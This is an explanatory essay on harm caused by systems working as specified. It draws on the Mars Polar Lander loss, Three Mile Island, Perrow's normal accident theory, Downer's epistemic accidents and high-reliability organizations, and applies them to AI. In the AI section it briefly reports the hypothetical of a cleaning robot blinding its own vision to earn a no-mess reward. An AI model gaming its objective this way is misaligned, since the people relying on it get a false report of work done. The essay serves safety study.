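# When AI systems cause harm while working as specified, and what accident theory says about fault

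## What it means to cause harm while working as specified

An automated system can cause harm even when no part of it breaks and it does what its makers built or told it to do. Safety engineers have long studied such accidents in chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now cause them too. When nothing has broken, it is harder to tell what went wrong and who was at fault. The loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose landing logic fits on a single page, shows both difficulties.

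### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

The lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. Its three legs were to unfold about 1,500 metres above the surface, while the craft still hung from its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, because the descent engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The jolt of unfolding also triggered the sensors, which was normal behaviour for sensors of this kind. Engineers had seen this in tests, where the false signal typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds.

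The software sampled each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive samples in a row as touchdown. Any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more therefore registered as a landing, and one of between 10 and 20 sometimes did. The false landing had no immediate effect, because the software could not stop the engines until the radar showed a height of 40 metres, but it stayed in memory. At 40 metres, about a minute later, the software first checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position. The jolt was over by then and the sensors correctly showed no contact, so they passed. With a landing on record and the height condition met, the software shut the engines down. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second at that point, and it hit the ground at about 22 instead of the planned 2.4.

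A review board for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, reconstructed this sequence in the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, such as a damaged heat shield or a slope too steep to land on, but it had little doubt that this sequence caused the loss. In NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), a separate panel judged early shutdown almost certain if the lander got as far as firing its engines. An engineer found the flaw by luck while testing the next lander. He pressed a button that simulated touchdown, noticed that he was too early, let go, and saw the software order the shutdown anyway.

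### Specification, malfunction and hazard

A system's *specification* is its makers' record of what they mean it to do. It includes written requirements, instructions and stated conditions of use and, for a system that learns, the training objective and data labels. A *malfunction* is behaviour that departs from the specification. NASA had lost the lander's sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, to a clear malfunction ten weeks earlier. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, supplied navigation data in English units where the specification called for metric ones, and the orbiter flew into the Martian atmosphere.

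Whether the lander's software worked as specified depends on which document one takes as the specification. The requirements for the whole spacecraft barred any use of the sensor data above 40 metres (12 metres in an earlier version), but gave no reason and did not mention the jolt. Engineers omitted this restriction when they carried the requirements over into the software requirements. The programmers' code met the software requirements, which still called for sampling the sensors throughout the descent and treating two positive readings in a row from a healthy sensor as a landing.

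The experts who studied the loss disagree on how to describe it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used it as an example in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the paper that introduced her accident model STAMP. She holds that the components "did not fail in terms of not satisfying their specified requirements". JPL wrote that the software "was not properly implemented". NASA's panel found that there was no software requirement to clear false signals, but attributed the underlying cause to inadequate software design and testing. Leveson and JPL are both right, because the software met the requirements in the document the programmers worked from but not those in the document above it.

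Leveson also describes a clearer case, at a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control where it was. When a signal indicated that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer did exactly what its requirements specified. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents were released into the air. This is an example of *specification-level harm*, which is harm caused by a system that met its specification, so that the flaw lies in what somebody specified or left out.

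The reactor was in a dangerous condition for some time before the valve opened. Safety engineers use the word *hazard* for a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies Leveson's approach to AI, adds that a hazard must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment and must be something people would want to prevent. Hot catalyst with too little cooling water meets this definition, and so does a spacecraft whose memory records a landing while it is still a kilometre up. Neither state required a malfunction, so a search for broken parts would have missed both.

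### Reliable parts and safe systems

*Reliability* is the probability that something will meet its specification over a given time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure it for a single valve. Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so nobody can call a valve safe without knowing what plant it is in. A system can have either property without the other. A lander that never left the launch pad would be useless but would hurt nobody, and the reactor's computer was entirely reliable even though the reactor was unsafe.

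Adding a spare, the usual way to raise reliability, may do little if the spare can fail for the same reason as the original. On the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, the main and backup guidance computers both ran a function left over from Ariane 4 that the new rocket did not need. Both encountered the same unexpected value and shut themselves down, as their designers had intended. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. Spares can also introduce new problems. On one experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem in flight testing came from the code that managed the duplication.

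In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson examined Ariane 5, the two Mars craft and two other losses of the late 1990s, and concluded that in most cases the parts worked as specified. "Most" is generous, because data for the Mars orbiter were in the wrong units, and a military satellite ended up in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong constant into the flight software of its Titan rocket. The Titan software arguably handled that constant as its programmers intended, so whether it worked as specified depends on whether the specification covers the constants as well as the code.

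Engineers make this distinction when they check a system. In *verification*, they check whether they built the system as specified, and in *validation*, whether they specified the right system. The lander's software did well on verification. Its tests covered the stated requirements, which did not include the missing sentence. Engineers simulated a sensor stuck in the "on" position, and the software correctly ignored it. This gave them some confidence in the design, but they never simulated a signal that came and went.

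A test of the whole spacecraft might have caught the mistake. In June 1998 engineers unfolded the legs with the landing code running, but they had wired the sensors wrongly because of an error in a drawing, so no signal appeared. They corrected the wiring but did not unfold the legs again.

Better validation would have helped here, but *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the lessons of past disasters to AI, describes a limit to it. (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) Both kinds of check compare behaviour with a specification under conditions somebody thought of beforehand, and neither generally captures how a complex system will behave in use. Kroll and colleagues object that AI developers routinely treat a model's score on a "safety" or "fairness" benchmark as though it established the safety of everything built around the model.

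### Why learned systems are harder to judge

The lander's programmers worked from a short numbered list, and one can still check the code against it. A learned system has no such single document. Its developers choose a training objective, which is a formula that scores the system's outputs, and adjust the system until it scores well. Other people label the data it learns from. Whoever deploys it adds instructions, often in ordinary language, and the company may have a written policy on how the system should behave. All of these are part of the specification, and they may not agree.

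*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to show how a training objective can go wrong. If the robot is rewarded when it detects no mess, it can switch off its own vision and still satisfy the objective perfectly. The robot is also meant to throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and this example can be extended to show how different parts of a specification can conflict. Suppose that the people who labelled the training pictures marked old phones as rubbish, that company policy forbids throwing out anyone's belongings, and that a manager tells the robot to clear every desk by six. If the robot then throws away a phone, it has followed the labels and the instruction but broken the policy. Unless somebody had settled beforehand which takes priority, there is no fact of the matter about whether the robot malfunctioned.

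*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes a real case with the same structure. A single misplaced character in code led developers to train a language model to be as offensive as possible while its sentences stayed fluent. The code did not match what the developers wanted, but the training process correctly optimized the objective in the code.

The first commonly cited statement of this idea in AI safety is Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident. They summarize an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise when people design a real-world AI system badly. More fully, they define it as a situation in which a designer had a certain objective or task in mind, "perhaps informally specified", but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Because this definition depends on what the designer intended, a system can meet every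 written requirement and still have an accident.

The definition also covers more than specification-level harm. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designer may have chosen a wrong objective, which leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The objective may be right but impractical to check often, so that the system extrapolates badly from a few samples. Or the objective may be right but the training data too few or badly chosen. Anyone would count a wrong objective as a flaw in the specification, but bad data are harder to classify. If the labels are part of the specification, as they are in the definition above, then a model that faithfully reproduces bad labels has met that part of it, whereas a model that learned good labels poorly has malfunctioned.

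Later writers still use the word "accident" but define it differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* distinguishes accidents from misuse, where people intend the harm, and from misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real deployments to find what the original definitions miss. One gap is that the 2016 wording refers to a single designer with a purpose in mind, while both the lander and modern AI products had more than one designer.

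The phrase about perfect learning suggests a workable test for whether an incident counts as specification-level harm. A layer of the specification was flawed if the harm would still have happened had the system met that layer perfectly. The test uses the specification as it stood before the event, because after an accident anyone can write a requirement that the system broke. By this test, the reactor incident counts as specification-level harm and the loss of the Climate Orbiter does not. The loss of Mars Polar Lander counts when judged against the software requirements, but not against those for the spacecraft. Several AI incidents are just as open to dispute, and people who agree on what happened can still disagree about whether anything malfunctioned.

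### What "fault" can mean

Saying that someone was at fault for an accident may mean that they helped cause it (*causal contribution*), that they deserve blame for it (*moral blame*), or that the law can hold them responsible for it (*legal liability*). These often apply to different people.

Causal contribution is the easiest to find, because many things contribute to an accident. For Mars Polar Lander, they include whoever left out the sentence, the error in the wiring drawing, and the absence of the engineer responsible for the sensors from the code review meetings. A shortage of money also contributed. NASA's panel calculated that the project behind the two Mars craft was at least 30 percent short of the funds it needed, and JPL found that much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80.

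The choice of which cause to emphasise usually does much to determine who is blamed. In 1995 an American Airlines crew near Cali, Colombia, meant to select a radio beacon called Rozo but entered only the letter R. That code belonged to a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson gives seven explanations for that keystroke, all consistent with the facts. They include a pilot who did not check the new course, a chart and a flight computer that used different codes for the same beacon, an airline that had not warned its crews about duplicate codes, and the lack of any international standard for such databases.

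Someone who helped cause a harm is morally to blame only if they could have known better and acted differently. By that standard, the lander's programmers deserve little blame, because nobody had told them about the jolt. The managers are harder to judge. According to NASA's panel, headquarters set out objectives and constraints, JPL took them as fixed orders and believed that no cost increase was possible, and headquarters took JPL's positive replies as agreement. The panel held senior management at NASA, JPL and Lockheed Martin accountable for not ensuring that the project had adequate resources. That criticism is fair, but each group of managers could sincerely have thought this was someone else's responsibility.

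A company can be legally liable even when its staff behaved reasonably, and people who behaved badly may not be liable if they broke no legal duty. Under product law, a product that works exactly as designed can still be legally defective.

Deciding what to repair is separate from all of these questions. Leveson observes that people investigate accidents either to assign blame or to prevent the next one, and that investigators who want someone to blame tend to stop once they find a suitable person. The team for the 2001 mission made the narrow repair to the lander's code, adding one line to clear the stored landing signal before each new reading. JPL's board also asked for wider repairs, including stress tests for hidden software flaws and a limit on long overtime. None of these repairs required deciding who was at fault, and the engineer who added the line need not have had any part in leaving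 it out.

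## Three Mile Island and Perrow's claim that some accidents are normal

After a reactor partly melted down at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, several official accounts blamed the operators. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued instead, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), that nobody could have prevented the accident, and that accidents of this kind are bound to happen in some systems however carefully people run them. His theory became one of the best-known explanations of why complex systems fail.

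### The accident

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 the plant's second reactor was running at 97 percent of full power. Water had leaked through a faulty valve into some air-controlled equipment, and this probably caused the pumps that fed water to the steam generators to stop. The steam generators normally drew heat from the reactor's cooling water, which now grew hotter and expanded, raising its pressure. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that regulates this pressure, and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump stopped. So far the plant had responded as designed. The core still needed cooling, because radioactive material keeps giving off heat after a shutdown.

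The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving a signal to open, not the valve's actual position. The light had been added recently, after an earlier failure of the same valve.

Meanwhile, backup pumps had started up to feed the steam generators, but two closed valves blocked their pipes. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. An operator opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay did not significantly affect the damage, but it added to the confusion.

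Two minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen so far that emergency pumps started forcing about 3,800 litres of water a minute into the reactor's cooling system. The operators had no instrument that measured the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer. That level kept rising even though the reactor was losing water, partly because steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the pressurizer. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely ("going solid"), because they could then lose control of the pressure and damage the plant. They therefore switched off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 400 litres a minute.

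About a hundred alarms went off within minutes. Over the next two hours the top of the core boiled dry, and at 6:22 the operators closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. More than half of the core melted, but very little radiation escaped. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the two million people in the area received on average about a sixth of the dose of a chest X-ray.

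### Whether the operators were at fault

Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, said the accident would have been trivial if the operators had followed the correct procedures. A commission appointed by the US president criticized everyone involved but called the operators' actions the major cause. Consultants to the NRC disagreed and attributed the operators' mistakes to the equipment, procedures and training.

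Perrow argues that cutting the emergency water became an error only in hindsight. The readings were contradictory, with low pressure in the reactor and a rising level in the pressurizer. The operators had to decide whether to leave the pumps on before they could know what kind of accident this was. Some Babcock & Wilcox experts had feared that leaving them on in such a case would fill the pressurizer. After Three Mile Island, the company told operators to leave the pumps on. That instruction proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the experts moved back towards the earlier one. Perrow adds that investigators notice broken rules only when something goes wrong, so operators get no credit when breaking a rule works.

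The operators' failure to notice the open valve looks harder to excuse, though an existing leak masked the problem. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 93°C in the pipe below the valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the pipe reached about 140°C. But the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks and the pipe often ran hot, so the operators thought little of the high temperature.

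### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* sets out the general theory. Nothing people build is perfect, and a failure can arise in any of six kinds of component: the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Engineers add safeguards, which usually cope with a single failure. Occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards. Perrow calls the result a *system accident* or *normal accident*. By "normal" he means inevitable in certain systems, and he accepts that such accidents are rare. He counts four failures at Three Mile Island and says the plant would have handled any one of them easily.

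Two properties make a system prone to these accidents. The first, *interactive complexity*, is how much its parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see. It increases when parts sit close together, when one part serves several others, and when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense. An assembly line is *linear*, because a fault in the middle is easy to see and affects only the steps after it.

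*Tight coupling* is a lack of slack, so that one event quickly forces the next and leaves little time to intervene. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, whereas those in other companies' reactors took 15 or 30. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Perrow combines the two properties in a chart, and these are some of the systems he places on it:

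| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

System accidents occur mainly in the top right of Perrow's chart. When a dam breaks, the consequences may be terrible and impossible to stop, but the cause is usually one part that failed in a way engineers understand. Perrow calls this a *component failure accident*. He thinks such accidents are preventable and far more common than system accidents.

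Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage, because they need central and local control at once, and Perrow found no good way to combine the two. Control has to be central because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But the people closest to the equipment also need authority to act, because in a complex system only they can make sense of a strange combination of small faults.

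Extra safeguards do not necessarily help either, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes such an accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. More warnings can also cause trouble. American nuclear plants were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and Perrow says the NRC had no reasonable system for analysing them.

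Perrow therefore thinks that if a system is both complex and tightly coupled, and an accident in it could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, society should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be simpler and have more slack. He also suggests moving dangerous plants away from cities and making their owners bear the full cost of accidents. He sees no engineering need to put spent fuel pools on top of reactors, as some plants do, and gives this as an example of needless coupling.

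### Accidents in which nothing failed

In Perrow's theory, an accident starts with failures. But trading programs followed their instructions during the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed. Whether the theory covers such a case depends on what counts as a failure.

If a component fails only when it departs from its specification, Perrow's theory does not cover harm from a system that works as specified. At the English chemical reactor, the computer froze the controls as its requirements specified, so only the gearbox, which was low on oil, can have failed, and a system accident requires more than one failure. Complexity and coupling might still help explain what happened, since parts that work correctly can also affect one another in unforeseen ways, but that explanation would extend Perrow's theory.

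Alternatively, a component may count as having failed if its design was bad, even if it worked as designed. Perrow seems to use "failure" in this sense. One of the four failures he lists at Three Mile Island is that of a newly installed safety device, which must be the valve's indicator light, and the light worked as designed. On this reading, the chemical reactor accident could have been a system accident, because the low oil and the rule about freezing the controls did damage only in combination.

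The broader reading fits Perrow's own examples better, but it has two awkward consequences. First, a specification that causes harm on its own, such as a training objective that rewards the wrong thing, is a single failure. Perrow would have to call the result a component failure accident, and therefore preventable, even if nobody could have known the objective was wrong. Second, after any accident somebody can point to a design that should have been different. If that is enough to show that a component failed, then every accident involves a failure, and saying so doesn't help explain any of them.

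### Downer's epistemic accidents

The sociologist John Downer, in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), describes the *epistemic accident*, which is closer to specification-level harm. It happens because a technical assumption that people had good reasons to hold turns out to be false, and one such assumption is enough to cause it.

His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots managed to land. Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Straps between the small panels of its skin were supposed to stop any tear before it spread, and the design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches.

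Boeing had also tested the design. Its engineers believed a broken engine blade would cause the largest tears, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section, and the skin opened safely. They then pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as often as the aircraft's planned life required, and no major cracks appeared. But the test fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had flown in warm, salty air, which had corroded the metal where the glue was poor. Tiny cracks formed around a row of rivets and suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop. Engineers had known about such cracks but believed they grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch.

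Downer argues that better testing cannot remove this problem altogether. Engineers cannot reproduce every condition a machine will operate under, so they have to decide which ones matter, and they base that decision on the same beliefs the test is supposed to check. He may be too generous to the airline in the Aloha case, since US investigators criticized its maintenance. The airline replied that it had complied with every requirement.

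The exact combination of faults that caused the normal accident at Three Mile Island may never occur again, and engineers learned little from it about valves or warning lights. An epistemic accident comes from a false belief built into every copy of a design, so it is likely to happen again until somebody corrects the belief. Investigators can learn a great deal from it. Downer also expects epistemic accidents to be most common in highly innovative systems, whose makers have little experience to draw on.

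Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, applies the idea to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. The plant's flood defences performed as designed, but the designers, using the best earthquake science of their day, had underestimated the largest possible tsunami. Downer concedes that the science had arguably advanced before 2011, which weakens the excuse for the people running the plant by then.

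An accident is epistemic only if the belief behind it was reasonable, which excludes many cases of specification-level harm. The loss of Mars Polar Lander, for example, was not an epistemic accident, because engineers already knew about the false landing signals.

### How well the evidence supports Perrow

Critics have questioned whether even Three Mile Island was a normal accident. On 24 September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only nine percent of its capacity and was not damaged. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox investigated, and he and his superior urged the company to warn every plant with similar equipment. Their memo went from office to office for months. When a colleague asked a manager about it in passing, the manager replied, more or less, that it was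 okay. The company sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island.

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), Hopkins concludes that it was not and attributes the accident to management failures, especially failures to pass on information. Perrow had already answered this kind of criticism, arguing that the manager had more urgent work, much of it apparently the result of new safety rules, and that only hindsight shows which of thousands of warnings mattered. That is a fair point about warnings in general but a weak one about this memo, which identified the mistake the operators later made. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations for the US Congress, found that the NRC had also known about many of the plant's deficiencies for some time. The accident was probably preventable, which is awkward for Perrow because it is his main example. This does not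 show that every such accident is preventable, and Downer observes that few critics deny that normal accidents exist. Critics mostly dispute how common such accidents are and how useful the theory is.

In a footnote to his book, Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems on his chart were from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. If so, the accidents would be expected to match the chart. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), quote this footnote and argue that he should have classified individual designs instead of whole industries. For example, Perrow puts space missions in the most dangerous corner, although spacecraft designers deliberately use loose coupling.

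Leveson and colleagues also compare Perrow's chart with accident records. Nuclear weapons and airliners are in the dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airlines have very few crashes. Mining and manufacturing are in safer positions but have many accidents. This comparison is less damaging to Perrow than it looks, because he was ranking systems by their risk of system accidents, which he considers rare everywhere, and he attributes most accidents in mines and factories to component failures. The high-accident factories that Leveson and colleagues mention also include chemical plants, which Perrow himself put in the dangerous corner.

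Perrow's supporters reply that a good record may be partly luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. He compared Perrow's theory with the rival view that well-run organizations can avoid such accidents, and judged the rival view inadequate. According to Perrow, Sagan also added a reason to expect accidents: groups within the military protected their own interests, so training was poor and people often failed to learn from mistakes. But Leveson and colleagues note that one can read the same near misses as evidence of luck or of good defences. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how close each incident came to disaster.

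A better test would measure complexity and coupling separately from the accident record. Wolf and Berniker did this for the petroleum industry in 1999, and Wolf went on to study petrochemical plants and refineries. Perrow reports that this work supported and extended his theory. It partly answers the charge of circularity, but the evidence comes from a single industry, and finding that complex plants have more accidents does not show that any particular accident was inevitable.

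Perrow fared less well with the year 2000 computer bug, which he discussed in the 1999 edition of his book as the "quintessential" normal accident of the time. Many systems failed when the date changed, but the failures stayed isolated. He gave much of the credit to repairs made beforehand, and also conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

The claim that accidents are inevitable is the weakest part of the theory. Dulac and colleagues point out that Perrow treats extra safeguards as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections or build in more slack, and these changes often make the system simpler. Perrow also recommends redesign, so the disagreement is partly about how often owners will accept the loss of efficiency.

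### Applying the theory to AI

Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI regulation in a 2018 paper on "normal AI accidents". Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy build on his work in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023) and cite him among those who warn that companies racing to release products may neglect testing. They consider AI models highly complex because nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its output. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, and developers could check the result of each one, but a single neural network now does the whole job without such checkpoints.

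At the time they thought AI was only loosely coupled, since few systems connected one model to another. They expected this to change, and it has, because companies now use models as agents that operate other software. Their example is a language model that controls a car's brakes and steering, and they suggest loosening the coupling by making the driver confirm each operation. They add two risk factors to Perrow's. AI is easy to obtain, so failures can start in many places at once, and it is incomplete, meaning a model may work well in one setting and badly in another.

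Perrow's theory fits future AI systems better than it fits the incidents that Bianchi and colleagues list. In one incident, Facebook's translation software turned "good morning" into "attack them" and police arrested an innocent man. People acted on one bad output, and there is no sign that several small technical failures interacted. Bianchi and colleagues also say Chernobyl happened much as Perrow had described, but Perrow did not class it as a system accident because the people involved had made large, avoidable mistakes. They also reject his most radical advice because they think abandoning AI is not an option.

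### Who is to blame for a normal accident

If an accident was unforeseeable, the operators deserve little blame. Perrow focuses instead on the people who chose to build and run the system. Babcock & Wilcox had designed its reactor to keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved money but made the plant depend heavily on the relief valve. The company gave up this feature after the accident. It could have done so earlier, whereas the operators had no say in the design.

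Perrow thinks owners resist calling an accident normal because they would be admitting that the system itself is dangerous and will have more accidents. If they can present it as a freak event, nobody is liable. If they can trace it to one broken part or one careless operator, they can fix the part or retrain the operator and carry on. One can reject Perrow's theory and still agree with him that operators should not take the blame. Hopkins argues that attributing accidents to management failures protects operators just as well.

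Even the designers may be blameless in an epistemic accident. Downer discusses a bacterium that a German company modified in the 1990s to turn farm waste into alcohol. Early safety tests used sterile soil, but when researchers in Oregon tested the bacterium in living soil, their wheat plants died within two weeks. Critics dispute how close anyone came to releasing it. Downer finds it hard to say who would have been at fault if it had spread, since the scientists would have followed every required procedure. But if regulators neglected to test a future bacterium in living soil and it destroyed crops, he would not call that an epistemic accident, because they would already have known what to look for.

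## Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the case for high reliability

Perrow expected accidents in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled. In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that seemed to run dangerous systems of this kind for long periods with very few serious accidents. The group called them *high-reliability organizations* (HROs). Examples included US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. The researchers credited much of this record to how people worked together, and their account became the main rival to Perrow's.

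### What the researchers saw

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, considered carriers the most extreme of these cases. Aircraft took off and landed in quick succession on a short, moving deck, among fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew were about 20 years old and new to the work. Half the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months. The manuals explained individual tasks but included little about how to fit them together, so people learned much of the job from those already doing it.

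Despite a carrier's steep formal hierarchy, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck could halt flight operations if he saw danger, and had a duty to do so. His superiors might criticize the decision later, but they did not punish him if he was wrong and often congratulated him publicly if he was right. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* (2018), later described this as a general pattern. In emergencies and at busy times, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank, and in routine periods the hierarchy took over again.

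Crew members also checked one another's work constantly. A landing aircraft catches a cable with its hook, and arresting-gear engines below deck absorb the force. Separate teams set four of these engines by hand to suit the aircraft's weight. Too heavy a setting can tear out the hook, and too light a one can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. As many as a dozen people around the ship listened in on the settings, and crews repeated them at two other stations.

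The *Enterprise* took its 250,000th such landing in April 1987. Those landings had required about a million individual settings, and there was no record of a wrong one causing the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimated that the entire US fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. These figures are impressive, but the Navy did not document errors corrected in time, so nobody can tell from them how many mistakes the checks caught.

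Training never stopped, and most people on board were learning one job while teaching another. Rochlin and colleagues thought the high turnover helped, because newcomers questioned old routines and nobody had time to grow complacent. To save money, the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

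Air traffic controllers worked under calmer conditions. They had long training and stable teams, and they deliberately left a wide safety margin by following fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart.

### Five habits

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, identified five habits that they believed kept small errors from growing into disasters. One is *preoccupation with failure*, treating every lapse or near miss as a possible sign of trouble in the whole system. One sailor received a commendation for reporting that he had lost a tool, which could have wrecked a jet engine, even though his report grounded all the aircraft.

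*Reluctance to simplify* means distrusting any simple account of how things work. In *Sense and Reliability* (2003), an interview with Coutu, the psychologist Karl Weick gave an example from nuclear plants. When workers have to shut down the air supply, they check the whole system instead of relying on the blueprints, because someone may have added valves or pipes since the drawings were finished.

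Managers show *sensitivity to operations* when they keep their attention on the people doing the work. Weick says the most successful commanders at forest fires are those who listen best to the firefighters. As a counterexample, *High reliability organizations* (2019) mentions Boeing, which moved its headquarters to Chicago, far from its engineers and factories in Seattle.

*Commitment to resilience* is the ability to keep working, or recover quickly, after a surprise. Teams on a carrier's bridge normally worked below their capacity, so that others could take over if one could not do its job.

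The last habit is *deference to expertise*. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) describes what can happen without it. In May 2000 a crew lit a planned fire at Cerro Grande in New Mexico to clear dead wood and debris. At three in the morning Mike Powell, who was in charge of the fire, asked for twenty fresh firefighters by seven. The dispatcher replied that he could not approve this until his supervisor came in. The firefighters arrived at eleven, and two hours later the fire escaped. Strong winds then drove it into Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes. The damage came to about a billion dollars.

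Weick and colleagues present these habits as an answer to Perrow. They argue that alert people understand a complex system better and can interrupt a chain of events, which in effect loosens the coupling.

### Learning from mistakes without blame

People will report their own mistakes only if it is safe to do so. Weick calls it "idiotic" to isolate a failure and blame a culprit, since few failures are caused by one person. He tells Coutu about a Redstone missile that went out of control during testing before launch. An engineer admitted that he might have caused a short circuit, and the rocket scientist Wernher von Braun sent him a bottle of champagne. The engineer was right, and his admission avoided an expensive redesign. Weick and colleagues also cite a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson, who found that better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors than others because their staff were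 more open about them, so a low number of reported errors may be a bad sign.

An organization can investigate without blame and still be clear about who is in charge. Carrier officers planned the next day's flights by arguing with one another, but everyone knew which superior could settle the rare deadlock with an order. Rasmussen and Batstone (1989), in *Why Do Complex Organizational Systems Fail?*, summarize a similar argument by Zvi Lanir, who holds that people can safely act on their own initiative in special situations only because they follow strict discipline the rest of the time.

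One objection is that this approach can shield those in charge. Weick extends his leniency to executives, and says it is cruel to expect foresight from them that nobody has. That is fair when something truly unexpected happens, but less so when an executive knowingly cut the training budget. Investigators who ask only what the organization can learn may never ask who made that decision.

Inquiries that do assign blame can have the same fault. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents in the *Texas National Security Review*, observes that military operators usually staff the boards of inquiry and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The boards therefore tend not to examine the system's design, and the crew takes the blame. How far back and how high up investigators may look matters more than whether they assign blame. An organization can protect a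 sailor who reports a lost tool and still hold an official to account for a budget cut, as long as it keeps a record of who decided what.

### Did these organizations have an easier task?

The Berkeley group chose organizations with good records and then looked for what they did well. Leveson and colleagues object that this method cannot show that those practices caused the good records. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still chooses its cases this way, and that the original project covered only parts of each organization. On carriers, for example, the group studied flight operations. The *Enterprise* had an excellent landing record but ran aground on a rock off San Diego around the time of the study. The ship's navigation bridge worked under more formal rules than the flight deck, and Roberts thought the bridge would benefit from rules like the deck's.

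Leveson and colleagues also argue that designers built a good deal of slack into these systems. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits the contact between them and keeps aircraft well apart, so controllers usually have time to correct a mistake. The researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere. If these systems are loosely coupled, they do not belong in the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart, and their safety is not evidence against his theory.

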